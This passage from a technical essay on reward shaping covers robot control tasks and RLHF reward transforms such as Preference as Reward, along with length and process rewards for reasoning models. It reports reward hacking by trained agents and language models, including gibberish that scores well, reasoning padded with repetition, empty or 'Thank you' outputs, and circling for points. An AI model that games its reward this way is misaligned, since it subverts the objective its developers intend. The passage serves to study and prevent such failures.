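where s is its final state. Suppose the sibling ended against the wall, 2 metres from the goal. An episode that ends half a metre from the sibling and 2.5 metres from the goal gets −2. An episode that goes around the corner, ending 4 metres from the sibling and 5 metres from the goal, gets −1. Under the plain distance reward, going around the corner would have been the worse of the two.

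The method also leaves out of the update whichever episode ended closer to the goal, unless that episode reached the goal or the two ended within a threshold distance ε of each other. Including it in other cases would keep reinforcing the trap. As the agent gets better at reaching the goal, the reward turns back into the sparse one.

With this change, PPO found the goal of the point maze in all five runs. Hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed episodes as if their end points had been the goals, and a curiosity bonus each succeeded in one run of five. Sibling Rivalry also learned the pixel task and built Minecraft structures with high accuracy. However, the designer has to be able to repeat an episode's start and goal, and success depended strongly on choosing ε well in the longest U-shaped mazes, where nearly every point outside the trap gives a worse distance reward than the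 trap does.

### A pose the robot cannot hold

Exploration can't help when the target itself is impossible. Bora wanted the simulated humanoid to lift one leg and stand on the other. The reward compared the joint angles q with a hand-written reference motion:

exp(−‖q − q_ref‖² / σ²)

The reward included a large penalty for falling, and the robot kept both feet on the ground. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each change had its intended effect on the quantity it targeted, but none got the trained policy to stand on one leg once the exploration noise was off.

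The reference motion respected every joint limit, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot holding that pose would topple. Because falling lost so much reward, the best available policy was to stay upright and keep most joint angles near the reference. The reward did not require the robot to lift a foot. In one accepted attempt, the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, while the error averaged over all joints and the whole motion was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, or about 4 degrees.

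Bora explains that more shaping could not work because extra terms change which of the possible motions counts as closest to the reference, but can't make the reference possible. The exponential wasn't the cause, since a quadratic or linear error would have had the same impossible target pose.

The geometric repair was to lean the supporting leg sideways, which moves the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres per degree. The full correction needs about 22 degrees. Bora used 20 degrees, which is within the joint's limit of 27 and leaves an offset of 2 centimetres. The ankle turns back by the same angle to keep the foot flat.

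Even then, finding the lean through the reward was hard. A policy that had to discover it kept the joint between −1 and −3 degrees, although the target was −20. Bora therefore added the reference motion directly to the joint commands:

commanded angle = default angle + 0.5 · action + reference offset

The robot now performs the reference motion when the action is zero, so the policy only has to learn corrections. Even without learned corrections, the added reference kept the foot clear of the ground for the whole motion. It also made exploration easier, because random variations started from a motion that already worked.

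### Four causes

The cases come down to four causes, each with a different kind of remedy:

| Cause | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can collect a progress payment repeatedly | Bicycle | Charge for retreat |
| An event stands in for the goal | Soccer robot, boat, flipped brick | Reward the goal itself, or limit what the event can earn |
| A nearby optimum traps the learner | Mazes, pixel pictures, the brick that the arm never released | Better starting states or exploration |
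| The robot cannot reach the target | Leg lift | Correct the target |

Some of these cases have more than one cause. The boat is rewarded for hitting targets, which is a proxy for finishing, and it can collect that reward repeatedly because the targets reappear. The arm that flips the brick is also stuck at a local optimum, since a flipped brick earns 0.25 per step and a stacked one earns 1.

Designers can help diagnose these failures by comparing what the intended behaviour would earn under the specified reward with what the agent earns now. If the intended behaviour would earn less, as with the boat, more training makes the problem worse and the reward has to change. If it would earn more, the reward's best policy may be fine, and the designer should look at exploration. This comparison isn't possible for the leg lift, because the robot can't perform the intended behaviour.

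Of these cases, only the leg lift certainly involved an exponential term, and the exponential's shape did not cause the failure. The other failures can occur with any shaped reward, and the boat's can occur with any reward, shaped or not. Failures caused by the exponential itself, such as creeping forward or standing still when the commanded speed is low, tend to be less dramatic.

### How common are safe proxies?

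A designer might hope to find a specified reward that is simpler than the intended objective but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, showed how little room there is for that. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. Over the set of all stochastic policies, they proved, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. (This leaves aside the trivial case in which both rewards rank all policies identically.)

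The proof rests on the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Each reward therefore defines one direction of steepest improvement in the space of visit counts. When two such directions differ, some small change of policy goes up along one and down along the other. Take a robot that chooses once between three gaits:

| Gait | Intended objective | Specified reward |
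|---|---|---|
| Walks well | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffles | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |

The specified reward and the intended objective rank the gaits in the same order, so if the robot has to commit to one gait, no switch raises one column and lowers the other. A switch can do this if the robot is allowed to choose gaits at random. A policy that walks well 80 per cent of the time and stands still otherwise gets 0.8 in both columns. Switching from that policy to constant shuffling raises the specified reward to 0.9 but lowers the intended objective to 0.5.

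The theorem does not rule out two rewards sharing a best policy. In the example, walking well is best under both rewards, so a learner that optimises perfectly still learns to walk well. Unhackability is a much stronger condition, because it rules out any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order, including pairs that training would never compare. Skalse and colleagues also proved that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist for deterministic policies and for finite sets of stochastic ones.

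Potential-based shaping falls under the theorem's trivial case, because the shaped and unshaped rewards rank all policies identically. For ordinary shaping terms, the theorem means a designer can't establish safety over every possible policy. The practical risk depends on which policies the learner is likely to reach.

### More capable agents

Better learners can reach more policies, including ones that exploit flaws in the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported in 2022 that more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more. According to Bora's summary of their work, the change is sometimes abrupt.

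A small improvement in an agent's skill can abruptly change which policy earns the most reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat earns 0.2 points per second by racing. It can instead circle in a lagoon, passing three targets worth 1 point each every 10 seconds. If it hits a fraction p of them, it earns 0.3p points per second, so circling earns more than racing once p exceeds two thirds. When the agent improves from hitting 60 per cent of the targets to 70 per cent, its best policy changes from finishing the race to never finishing it, and tests of the weaker agent would not have revealed the problem.

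The cause of the failure determines whether this pattern applies. It applies to the boat and the soccer robot, where the unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended behaviour. In Trott and colleagues' mazes, a learner that explored better escaped the trap and did what the designer wanted. When the reference motion is impossible, greater capability helps little, because no learner can balance with its centre of mass beside its foot.

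Whether a shaped reward misleads an agent depends on the agent's experience as well as its capability. In *MPC-Injection*, the Go2 either vibrated its legs or trotted under the same reward, depending on the experience it learned from. If a reward scores such different behaviours almost equally, the agent can learn the wrong one without finding a very clever exploit.

In a 2026 revision, Bora treats the reference motion as a proxy, as well as the reward. The reference motion stands in for a skill just as the reward stands in for the intended behaviour, and in the leg lift the error was in the reference. The evidence for this view comes from the same single-seed experiment, but the argument about the impossible pose doesn't depend on the seed.

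### Hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposes a less demanding starting point. According to Bora, it defines reward hacking through the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy. The proxy only has to correlate with the true reward in the base policy's ordinary behaviour, rather than agree with it everywhere. This definition fits the boat's failure. Among boats that race normally, those that get further also hit more targets, so score and progress rise together, but this stops being true when a boat circles in the lagoon.

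The definition depends heavily on the choice of base policy. Suppose the creeping humanoid is commanded to stand still but drifts at speed v. The specified reward is the Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5 m/s plus a benefit of 0.77 per m/s of drift, and the true reward is −v. If the base policy drifts at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.88. By that measure the specified reward is a good proxy, and training on it slows the robot down.

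If the base policy drifts only between 0 and 0.1 m/s, the correlation is −0.97. In that range, the benefit of drifting outweighs the loss from the kernel, so more drift always increases the reward. The reward guides a robot well early in training but misleads it once it has nearly learned to stand still.

In sparse tasks, the correlation between a proxy and the true reward can be undefined. In Trott and colleagues' point maze, the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so a base policy that never reaches the goal gets 0 in every episode, and nothing can be correlated with a constant. A designer would first need some successful episodes, from a demonstrator or a better explorer, to check whether distance was a good proxy in that maze.

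## Exponential and sigmoid transforms in training language models

Nobody can write a reward formula for good chatbot answers the way designers do for robots, so developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to imitate human judgement. The reward model only estimates that judgement, and several groups have tried to make its output safer to use by passing it through a sigmoid or an exponential.

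In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 1 means a predicted probability of 73 per cent that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a difference of 3 means 95 per cent. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Most developers add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

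Reward scores keep rising after the differences in quality stop mattering. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that would beat a good reference answer 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. A reader would barely notice the difference, but the scores are 2.3 apart. With a KL weight of 1, the ideal trained model multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's score, so it favours the second answer by an extra factor of about ten.

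The higher a reward model scores an answer, the more likely the score is to be partly error. The reward model was trained on ordinary answers, but training the language model favors the answers that score highest, including those the reward model overrates.

A reward transform replaces the reward r with f(r) and, unlike a shaping term, adds no new measurement of the answer. An increasing f preserves the ranking of individual answers but can change the ranking of policies, because training compares their average rewards. Suppose one policy always scores 1 above the reference, and another scores 4 above it half the time and 1 below it otherwise. The raw averages are 1 and 1.5, so the second policy ranks higher. Applying a sigmoid to these differences before averaging gives 0.73 and 0.63, so the first ranks higher. The transform is meant to change which policy is best, whereas potential-based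 shaping is meant to preserve it.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a transform they call Preference as Reward:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of an answer that the starting model gave to the same prompt. The method averages over ten such references by default, but one worked about as well. Leaving out the reference worked much worse.

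By the Bradley-Terry formula, this reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one. Its slope is 1/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ), which happens to be the logistic kernel that Hwangbo and colleagues used for walking robots. The table compares it with a delayed sigmoid that Fu and colleagues also tried, 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 3))):

| Score minus reference | Sigmoid reward | Slope | Slope of the delayed sigmoid |
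|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |

When training starts, the language model's score is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. As the answers improve, the slope shrinks, so each further point of score adds less reward. A robot trained with an exponential kernel often starts in the kernel's flat tail instead.

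The sigmoid flattens roughly where the predicted preference becomes unreliable. Fu and colleagues compared the predicted preference with win rates judged by a separate language model and found that the two agreed up to about 0.8, then diverged. At 0.8 the sigmoid still has 64 per cent of its maximum slope, so it weakens the incentive to raise the score further but does not remove it.

The delayed sigmoid reverses this. Its slope at the start is nearly 700 times smaller than the ordinary sigmoid's, and it is steepest at a predicted preference of 95 per cent, well inside the unreliable region. In training, win rates were low at first, and reward hacking followed later. The delayed sigmoid is also bounded, so a bound alone doesn't prevent reward hacking.

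Fu and colleagues also prove that if the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ of 0.999, this limit is 1,000,000, which is too loose to show much about stability in practice. The variance of the sigmoid part alone can't exceed 0.25, because that part is given only once, at the end of the answer, and lies between 0 and 1. The same limit applies to any other function with that range. The theorem also requires the KL penalty on each token to stay small, which the sigmoid does not ensure.

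### The experiment on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, then compared answers produced after training with the starting model's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below correct for answer length because judges tend to favour long answers. On MT-Bench, a separate benchmark, the same judge gives marks out of 10.

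| Reward used in PPO | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 5.06 |

When trained on the unshaped score, the model eventually wrote gibberish that scored well. For example, when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial words.

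The clipped reward has no fixed upper limit, because its window moves up with the running mean as scores rise. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, so each new record reduces the reward added by one more point of score. This is a crude kind of saturation, and over one pass through the data it did almost as well as the sigmoid. The gap of 3.8 points between them is weak evidence for the sigmoid's particular curve, since the table gives no spread over repeated training runs. The difference was clearer in a second pass, when the win rate fell under min-max scaling but stayed high under the sigmoid.

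The gap between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent is between models taken from the end of the pass, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little for the best checkpoint along the way. Its main benefit is that the developer can be less exact about when to stop training. Fu and colleagues also used a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.005). A stronger penalty would probably have narrowed the gap, since raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate in other runs with the unshaped score.

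The log-sigmoid is the transform that Wang and colleagues derived:

reward = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

For helpfulness, r_ref is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. The logarithm lets a developer add up rewards for several qualities. Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of being good enough on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness, while another has 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw scores add up to the same total. But adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so the first gets the higher reward. As with multiplied kernels in a robot's reward, every factor has to be good.

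In their own tests on a small PaLM 2 model, Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid beat raw scores at every KL penalty strength. When Fu and colleagues trained with the log-sigmoid, the model ended up slightly worse than the one they started from, at least by the length-corrected win rate. One possible reason is that the log-sigmoid is bounded only above, so an answer 10 points below the reference gets a reward of about −10, which makes the critic harder to train. The models and KL penalties also differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

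### Why the sigmoid does less under GRPO

Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which needs no critic because it compares answers to the same prompt with each other. When they trained Meta's Llama3.1-8B on the unshaped score, its win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent during training. With the sigmoid, it fell only to about 62 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B finished with a slightly higher win rate when trained on the unshaped score, at 84 per cent compared with 81 per cent with the sigmoid.

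Fu and colleagues infer from this that the sigmoid works mainly by keeping the critic stable. GRPO's normalisation probably matters too, because it can undo most of the saturation that was supposed to stop the climb. If five answers score 6.0, 6.2, 6.4, 6.6 and 6.8 above the reference, the sigmoid squeezes their rewards into a range of 0.0014, but dividing by their standard deviation stretches them out again. The best answer's advantage is 1.41 with raw scores and 1.27 with the sigmoid.

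### What a win rate judged by another model can show

A fall in win rate to 0.1 per cent is hard to doubt, because nearly any judge can recognise gibberish. Differences of a few points are harder to interpret. Two members of the team labelled 200 comparisons by hand and agreed with each other on 78 per cent. They agreed with the automatic judge on about 75 per cent, and the win rates from their labels (70.0 and 71.5 per cent) were close to the judge's 68.5 per cent.

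That is reassuring, but the check covered a different experiment, which used another dataset and GPT-5-nano as the judge. It did not test DeepSeek-V3, which produced the 70.8 per cent figure. All 200 comparisons also came from training with the sigmoid, so they can't show how the judge rates the output of a model that has learned to exploit an unshaped score. If the judge and the reward model both overrate confident prose, for example, exploiting that bias will raise the win rate and look like an improvement.

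The benchmark also suits the sigmoid transform, because it measures win rate against the starting model and the average sigmoid reward is a prediction of that win rate. Min-max scaling optimises an average score, which is a slightly different goal. Win rate also ignores margins, so seven slightly better answers and three terrible ones still make 70 per cent. The sigmoid scored slightly higher on MT-Bench too, where marks don't depend on a comparison with the starting model.

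### When only the best of several answers counts

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) recommends a curve that gets steeper towards the top. This looks like the opposite advice, but it is meant for best-of-N, a common procedure that samples N answers and keeps only the one with the highest score.

Their method first replaces an answer's score with its rank u, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. They estimate u from 100 samples. When the model gives a single answer, the rank itself is the right reward. For best-of-4, they found exp(10u) came close to the optimum.

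For example, one policy might always give answers at rank 0.7, while another gives answers at rank 0.95 half the time and at rank 0.3 otherwise.

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate with one answer each | 70% | 62.5% |
| Win rate with the best of four each | 24% | 76% |
| Average of exp(10u) | 1,097 | 6,690 |

The best of four answers from the starting model is usually very good, and an answer at rank 0.7 beats all four only 0.7⁴ = 24 per cent of the time. The erratic policy produces at least one answer at rank 0.95 in 15 of 16 sets of four, and its bad answers are discarded, so an exponential reward favours it. If an attacker will pick the worst of several answers, as in repeated attempts to get harmful output, avoiding bad answers matters most. For this case, Balashankar and colleagues use −exp(−10u), which is steepest at low ranks.

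In tests on PaLM 2 models, the exponential improved best-of-4 win rates over the best earlier method by up to 3 points for helpful dialogue and up to 8 for summaries. The negative version gained up to 5 points on harmlessness.

For single answers, the two recommendations are nearly the same. Averaging the sigmoid over many reference answers gives the predicted share of them that the new answer beats, which is a softened version of u. Both groups would therefore base the reward on something close to the rank, so that extreme scores don't earn proportionally extreme rewards. They differ at the top ranks. Balashankar and colleagues' theory assumes the ranking is correct, and under exp(10u) the slope at rank 0.99 is nearly seven times the slope at 0.8. If many of the reward model's top-ranked answers are overrated, this reward trains the model to produce them, and best-of-N then selects them.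 The exponential is safer when the selection uses a more reliable signal than a learned score, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

Many developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the effect of errors in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under an exponential distribution.

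Suppose the chance that one of the starting model's answers scores above t is 1/t². About one answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this to one in a hundred gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of 0.00015. By going further into the tail, the policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so they are no more useful than before.

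The trick doesn't work when the score distribution has a light tail. If the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same two policies each need a divergence of about 10.

Bounding the reward for each answer removes the incentive to produce rare answers with extreme rewards. If each reward is between 0 and 1, an answer that comes up once in a hundred times can add at most 0.01 to the average. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding the average reward instead makes the problem worse, because the policy can reach the bound with a few extreme-reward answers and then minimise its KL penalty by leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

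Bounding the reward leaves errors in the scores uncorrected. An overrated answer that scores 6 points above the reference still gets a reward of 0.998, and if such answers are easy to produce, the policy can produce them all the time. Bounding can also misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that ignores huge losses because its reward can't reflect them.

Heavy tails are also an unlikely cause of Gemma2-2B's collapse. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed on realistic text. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and a gain of less than 0.03. They didn't search every possible sequence, and later reward models may differ. For present models, the more likely problem is that errors are common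 among high-scoring answers, in which case the sigmoid's falling slope matters more than its ceiling.

### Rewarding length

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. On mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer, so the main reward needs no reward model. Developers often also shape the reward to influence the length of the reasoning.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The models' responses grew until they reached the context limit, and accuracy fell. The researchers then used a cosine curve to make the reward vary smoothly with length. Shorter correct responses received a larger reward, while longer wrong responses received a smaller penalty to encourage the model to keep trying on hard questions.

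This made training more stable and improved accuracy. With enough training, though, the model began to pad its reasoning on hard questions with repetition, and it explored fewer alternative approaches. The padding is unsurprising given the formula, because a model with little chance of solving a problem can reliably reduce the penalty by producing more tokens, and repeating a sentence is the easiest way to do that. A penalty on repeated phrases helped, particularly when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole answer. When Yeo and colleagues let the reward for correct answers increase with length, the responses became far longer.

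*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports similar exploitation of rewards for longer answers. Such exploitation isn't inevitable. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained only on the format and length of its answers often repeated itself at first, mostly through formatting errors, but the repetition dropped after 15 training steps and stayed low.

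### Adding up rewards for steps

A process reward model can also guide a reasoning model by scoring each reasoning step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that using the sum of these scores as the return, as is standard, ruined the training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model within 25 training steps. The model learned to think without solving anything, because preliminary thinking tends to score well, while attempts at a solution can contain mistakes and score badly.

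Their remedy is to value a solution by its worst step. They multiply each step's reward rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, the lowest score gets most of the weight. For three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the plain sum is 2.3 and the weighted sum is 0.64. Another step at 0.9 would raise the plain sum by 0.9 but the weighted sum by only 0.01, so the model gains little by padding a solution with high-scoring steps.

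Training then stayed stable for over 200 steps, and average accuracy on five benchmarks reached 49.3 per cent, compared with 39.5 for the starting model. At step 270 reward hacking returned, and the model began to output "Thank you" or nothing at all. This happened because the process reward model scored each step without access to anything that came after it, and no transform of the scores could fix this. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised accuracy to 53.3 per cent.

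### Exponential penalties on length

Developers also want shorter reasoning, because every token costs money. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), some methods penalise length more on easy prompts than on hard ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) does this by including the factor 1 − exp(−αδ) in its penalty, where δ is how many of the sampled answers to a question were correct. The factor is therefore near zero on questions the model rarely solves. The penalty applies only to correct answers. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that a high penalty coefficient can push the reward for a long, correct answer towards zero, which leaves little reward for solving problems that need long reasoning.

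*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses an exponential to give users control over length. The prompt states an effort level b from 1 to 100, and the length term is

−min{C, k(b) · ℓ/L}, with k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L a reference length and C a cap. The penalty is linear in length. The exponential sets how much each token costs at a given effort level.

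The choice follows from assuming that each further token of reasoning improves the chance of solving a problem by an amount that decays with length ℓ as exp(−ℓ/s). The best place to stop is where this benefit equals the penalty for the token. Both are exponentials, so taking logarithms gives a preferred length that grows linearly with effort, by s/τ tokens per unit. With the invented values s = 10,000 and τ = 25, 25 more units of effort would raise the preferred length by 10,000 tokens.

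Raising the effort from 25 to 100 made answers two to three times as long on all eight reasoning benchmarks. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 25.3 to 65.6 per cent. On coding tasks, length also rose steadily, but accuracy sometimes levelled off or fell. The report does not compare the exponential with another penalty schedule, so the results show that the control works but not whether the exponential is the reason.

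The cap also creates a flat region, because extra tokens add no further penalty once the total reaches C, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes. This happens at a length of C · L/k(b), which is shortest at low effort, where the penalty per token is highest. When a model overruns on a hard problem, the penalty therefore stops discouraging extra tokens earliest at the lowest effort setting.

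## Checking a shaped reward before and after training

Many of the failures described so far are cheap to detect, and a designer can find several of them with a calculator before training starts. In the order in which a designer would reach them, the checks are:

| When | Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Write a success measure that is not the reward | High reward that passes for success |
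| Before | Rank a few hand-made trajectories | A reward that favours the wrong behaviour |
| Before | Compute each kernel's slope at a beginner's errors | Saturated terms |
| Before | Compare idling, quitting and finishing | Termination incentives |
| During | Log each term and the success measure separately | A rising total that hides a missed goal |
| After | Run the policy without exploration noise | Success that the noise produced |
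| After | Vary the weights, widths and learning settings | A reward that works in only one set-up |
| After | Remove the shaping | Behaviour that depends on the shaping |

### A success measure that nobody trains on

For the walking robot, success might mean that on at least 95 of 100 random commands, the robot keeps within 0.1 m/s of the commanded speed for 20 seconds, lifts each foot in turn and doesn't fall. The test can be too strict for an untrained robot to learn from, because the robot learns from the shaped reward instead. The designer should write the test before training, because afterwards they may be tempted to redefine success as whatever the robot does.

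If a robot earns a high reward but fails the test, the problem is in the reward rather than the learning. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving agents and found that 13 clearly used shaping terms, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Of the ten publications they studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping terms from the terms that described good driving. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the two parts separately and reporting the total for each.

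A success measure can have loopholes too, and trying to cheat it with a simple script can reveal them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this for the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids. One script made the robot hop facing backwards, and another made it rock in place. Both earned about as much of the benchmark's own reward as the best trained policies.

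### Ranking trajectories by hand

Suppose the walking robot's reward is exp(−e²/σ²) with σ = 0.5 m/s, minus a cost for effort. A fall ends the episode without a penalty. The designer imagines five behaviours and estimates the speed error (in m/s) and the effort cost per step for each, under a fast and a slow command:

| Behaviour | Error and effort, 1 m/s command | Error and effort, 0.2 m/s command |
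|---|---|---|
| Walks well | 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.05 and 0.20 |
| Walks too slowly | 0.3 and 0.25 | 0.1 and 0.18 |
| Vibrates its legs to slide along | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.15 |
| Stands still | 1 and 0.02 | 0.2 and 0.02 |
| Lunges and falls | 0.1 and 0.40 | 0.1 and 0.40 |

The fall comes after 50 steps, and the other behaviours last for 1,000. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its value over 1,000 steps and 39.5 times its value over 50. The totals are:

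| Behaviour | Wanted place | 1 m/s | 0.2 m/s | Repaired, 1 m/s | Repaired, 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks well | 1 | 69 | 79 | 69 | 74 |
| Walks too slowly | 2 | 45 | 78 | 45 | 60 |
| Vibrates | 3 or 4 | 79 | 84 | 39 | 39 |
| Stands still | 3 or 4 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 35 |
| Lunges and falls | 5 | 22 | 22 | −8 | −15 |

The original reward ranks three pairs of behaviors in the wrong order. Vibrating scores higher than walking under both commands because it tracks the speed equally well with less effort. Under the fast command, lunging and falling scores higher than standing still. Under the slow command, standing still scores higher than walking because the kernel is too wide for such a small error.

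The last two columns include three repairs: a penalty of 0.4 per step for travelling without lifting a foot, a penalty of 50 for falling (about 30 after discounting), and a width of 0.2 m/s for the slow command. The behaviours are now in the right order under both commands. All the numbers here are invented, but a designer with a simulator can script such behaviours and run the actual reward code on them.

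Knox and colleagues made a similar comparison for nine published driving rewards, between a car that stays parked and one that drives until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher total.

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favour taking far too much risk. Under the repaired reward and the fast command, walking well earns 69, standing still 0 and falling −8. Trying to walk is worth more than standing still even if nearly nine attempts in ten end in a fall. The fall penalty would have to be above 1,000 to make standing still the better choice whenever more than one attempt in ten ends in a fall. When Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the driving rewards, even the most cautious reward favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

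A harsh penalty could teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues say the designer can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

Designers often skip the totals and judge one state at a time. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent has to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. One participant chose these values:

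| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each value looks reasonable. A hungry agent at the water collects 0.3 on most steps, and a trip to the food risks getting thirsty on the way. Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent reasoned about how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task. Many of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners, so the ranking should include the hardest conditions the agent will meet.

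*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the ranking test into a score for how well the reward's ranking of sets of trajectories agrees with a person's preferences. The paper warns that the score can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person thinks.

### What a beginner will experience

Even if a reward ranks finished behaviours correctly, an untrained robot has to get from one to another by small improvements. Under the 1 m/s command, a robot that stands still is in the kernel's tail, where the slope is 0.15 reward per m/s. In the invented figures, the effort penalty is 0.28 larger for walking well than for standing still. If the penalty grows linearly with speed, moving at 0.1 m/s adds 0.021 to the tracking reward and 0.028 to the penalty. The first small step towards walking therefore lowers the total reward, even though the ranking is correct.

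The repairs made this worse, because a robot that has just started to shuffle now receives the penalty of 0.4 for not lifting its feet. The designer could phase in that penalty once the robot takes steps. Widening the kernel to σ = 1 m/s for the fast command would raise the slope to 0.74 and keep the five behaviours in the right order. The same calculation is worth doing for every kernel in the reward, ideally with errors measured while an untrained policy runs for a few seconds.

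The comparison of idling, quitting and finishing should also use values typical of early training. A robot that can't yet balance might thrash about, with an effort penalty of 0.8 per step. With a speed error of 1 m/s, carrying on is then worth about −78, while falling immediately is worth −50. The ranking did not show this incentive to fall because none of its five robots wasted that much effort. Capping the effort penalty at 0.4 or raising the fall penalty to 100 would remove the incentive.

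### During training: separate curves

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues had language models write rewards for small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and collected a high total, but solved the puzzle only about 5 per cent of the time. The total reward looks like progress, but plotting the step reward and the success rate separately would make the problem obvious.

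An automatic alarm for this pattern is harder to get right. Wang and colleagues used one that went off when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 per cent, then asked the language model to revise the reward. On another puzzle, switching the alarm off raised success from 71 to 100 per cent, though with only three runs per version. A shaped reward normally rises before success does, so an early gap between them can be harmless, but a persistent gap is more worrying.

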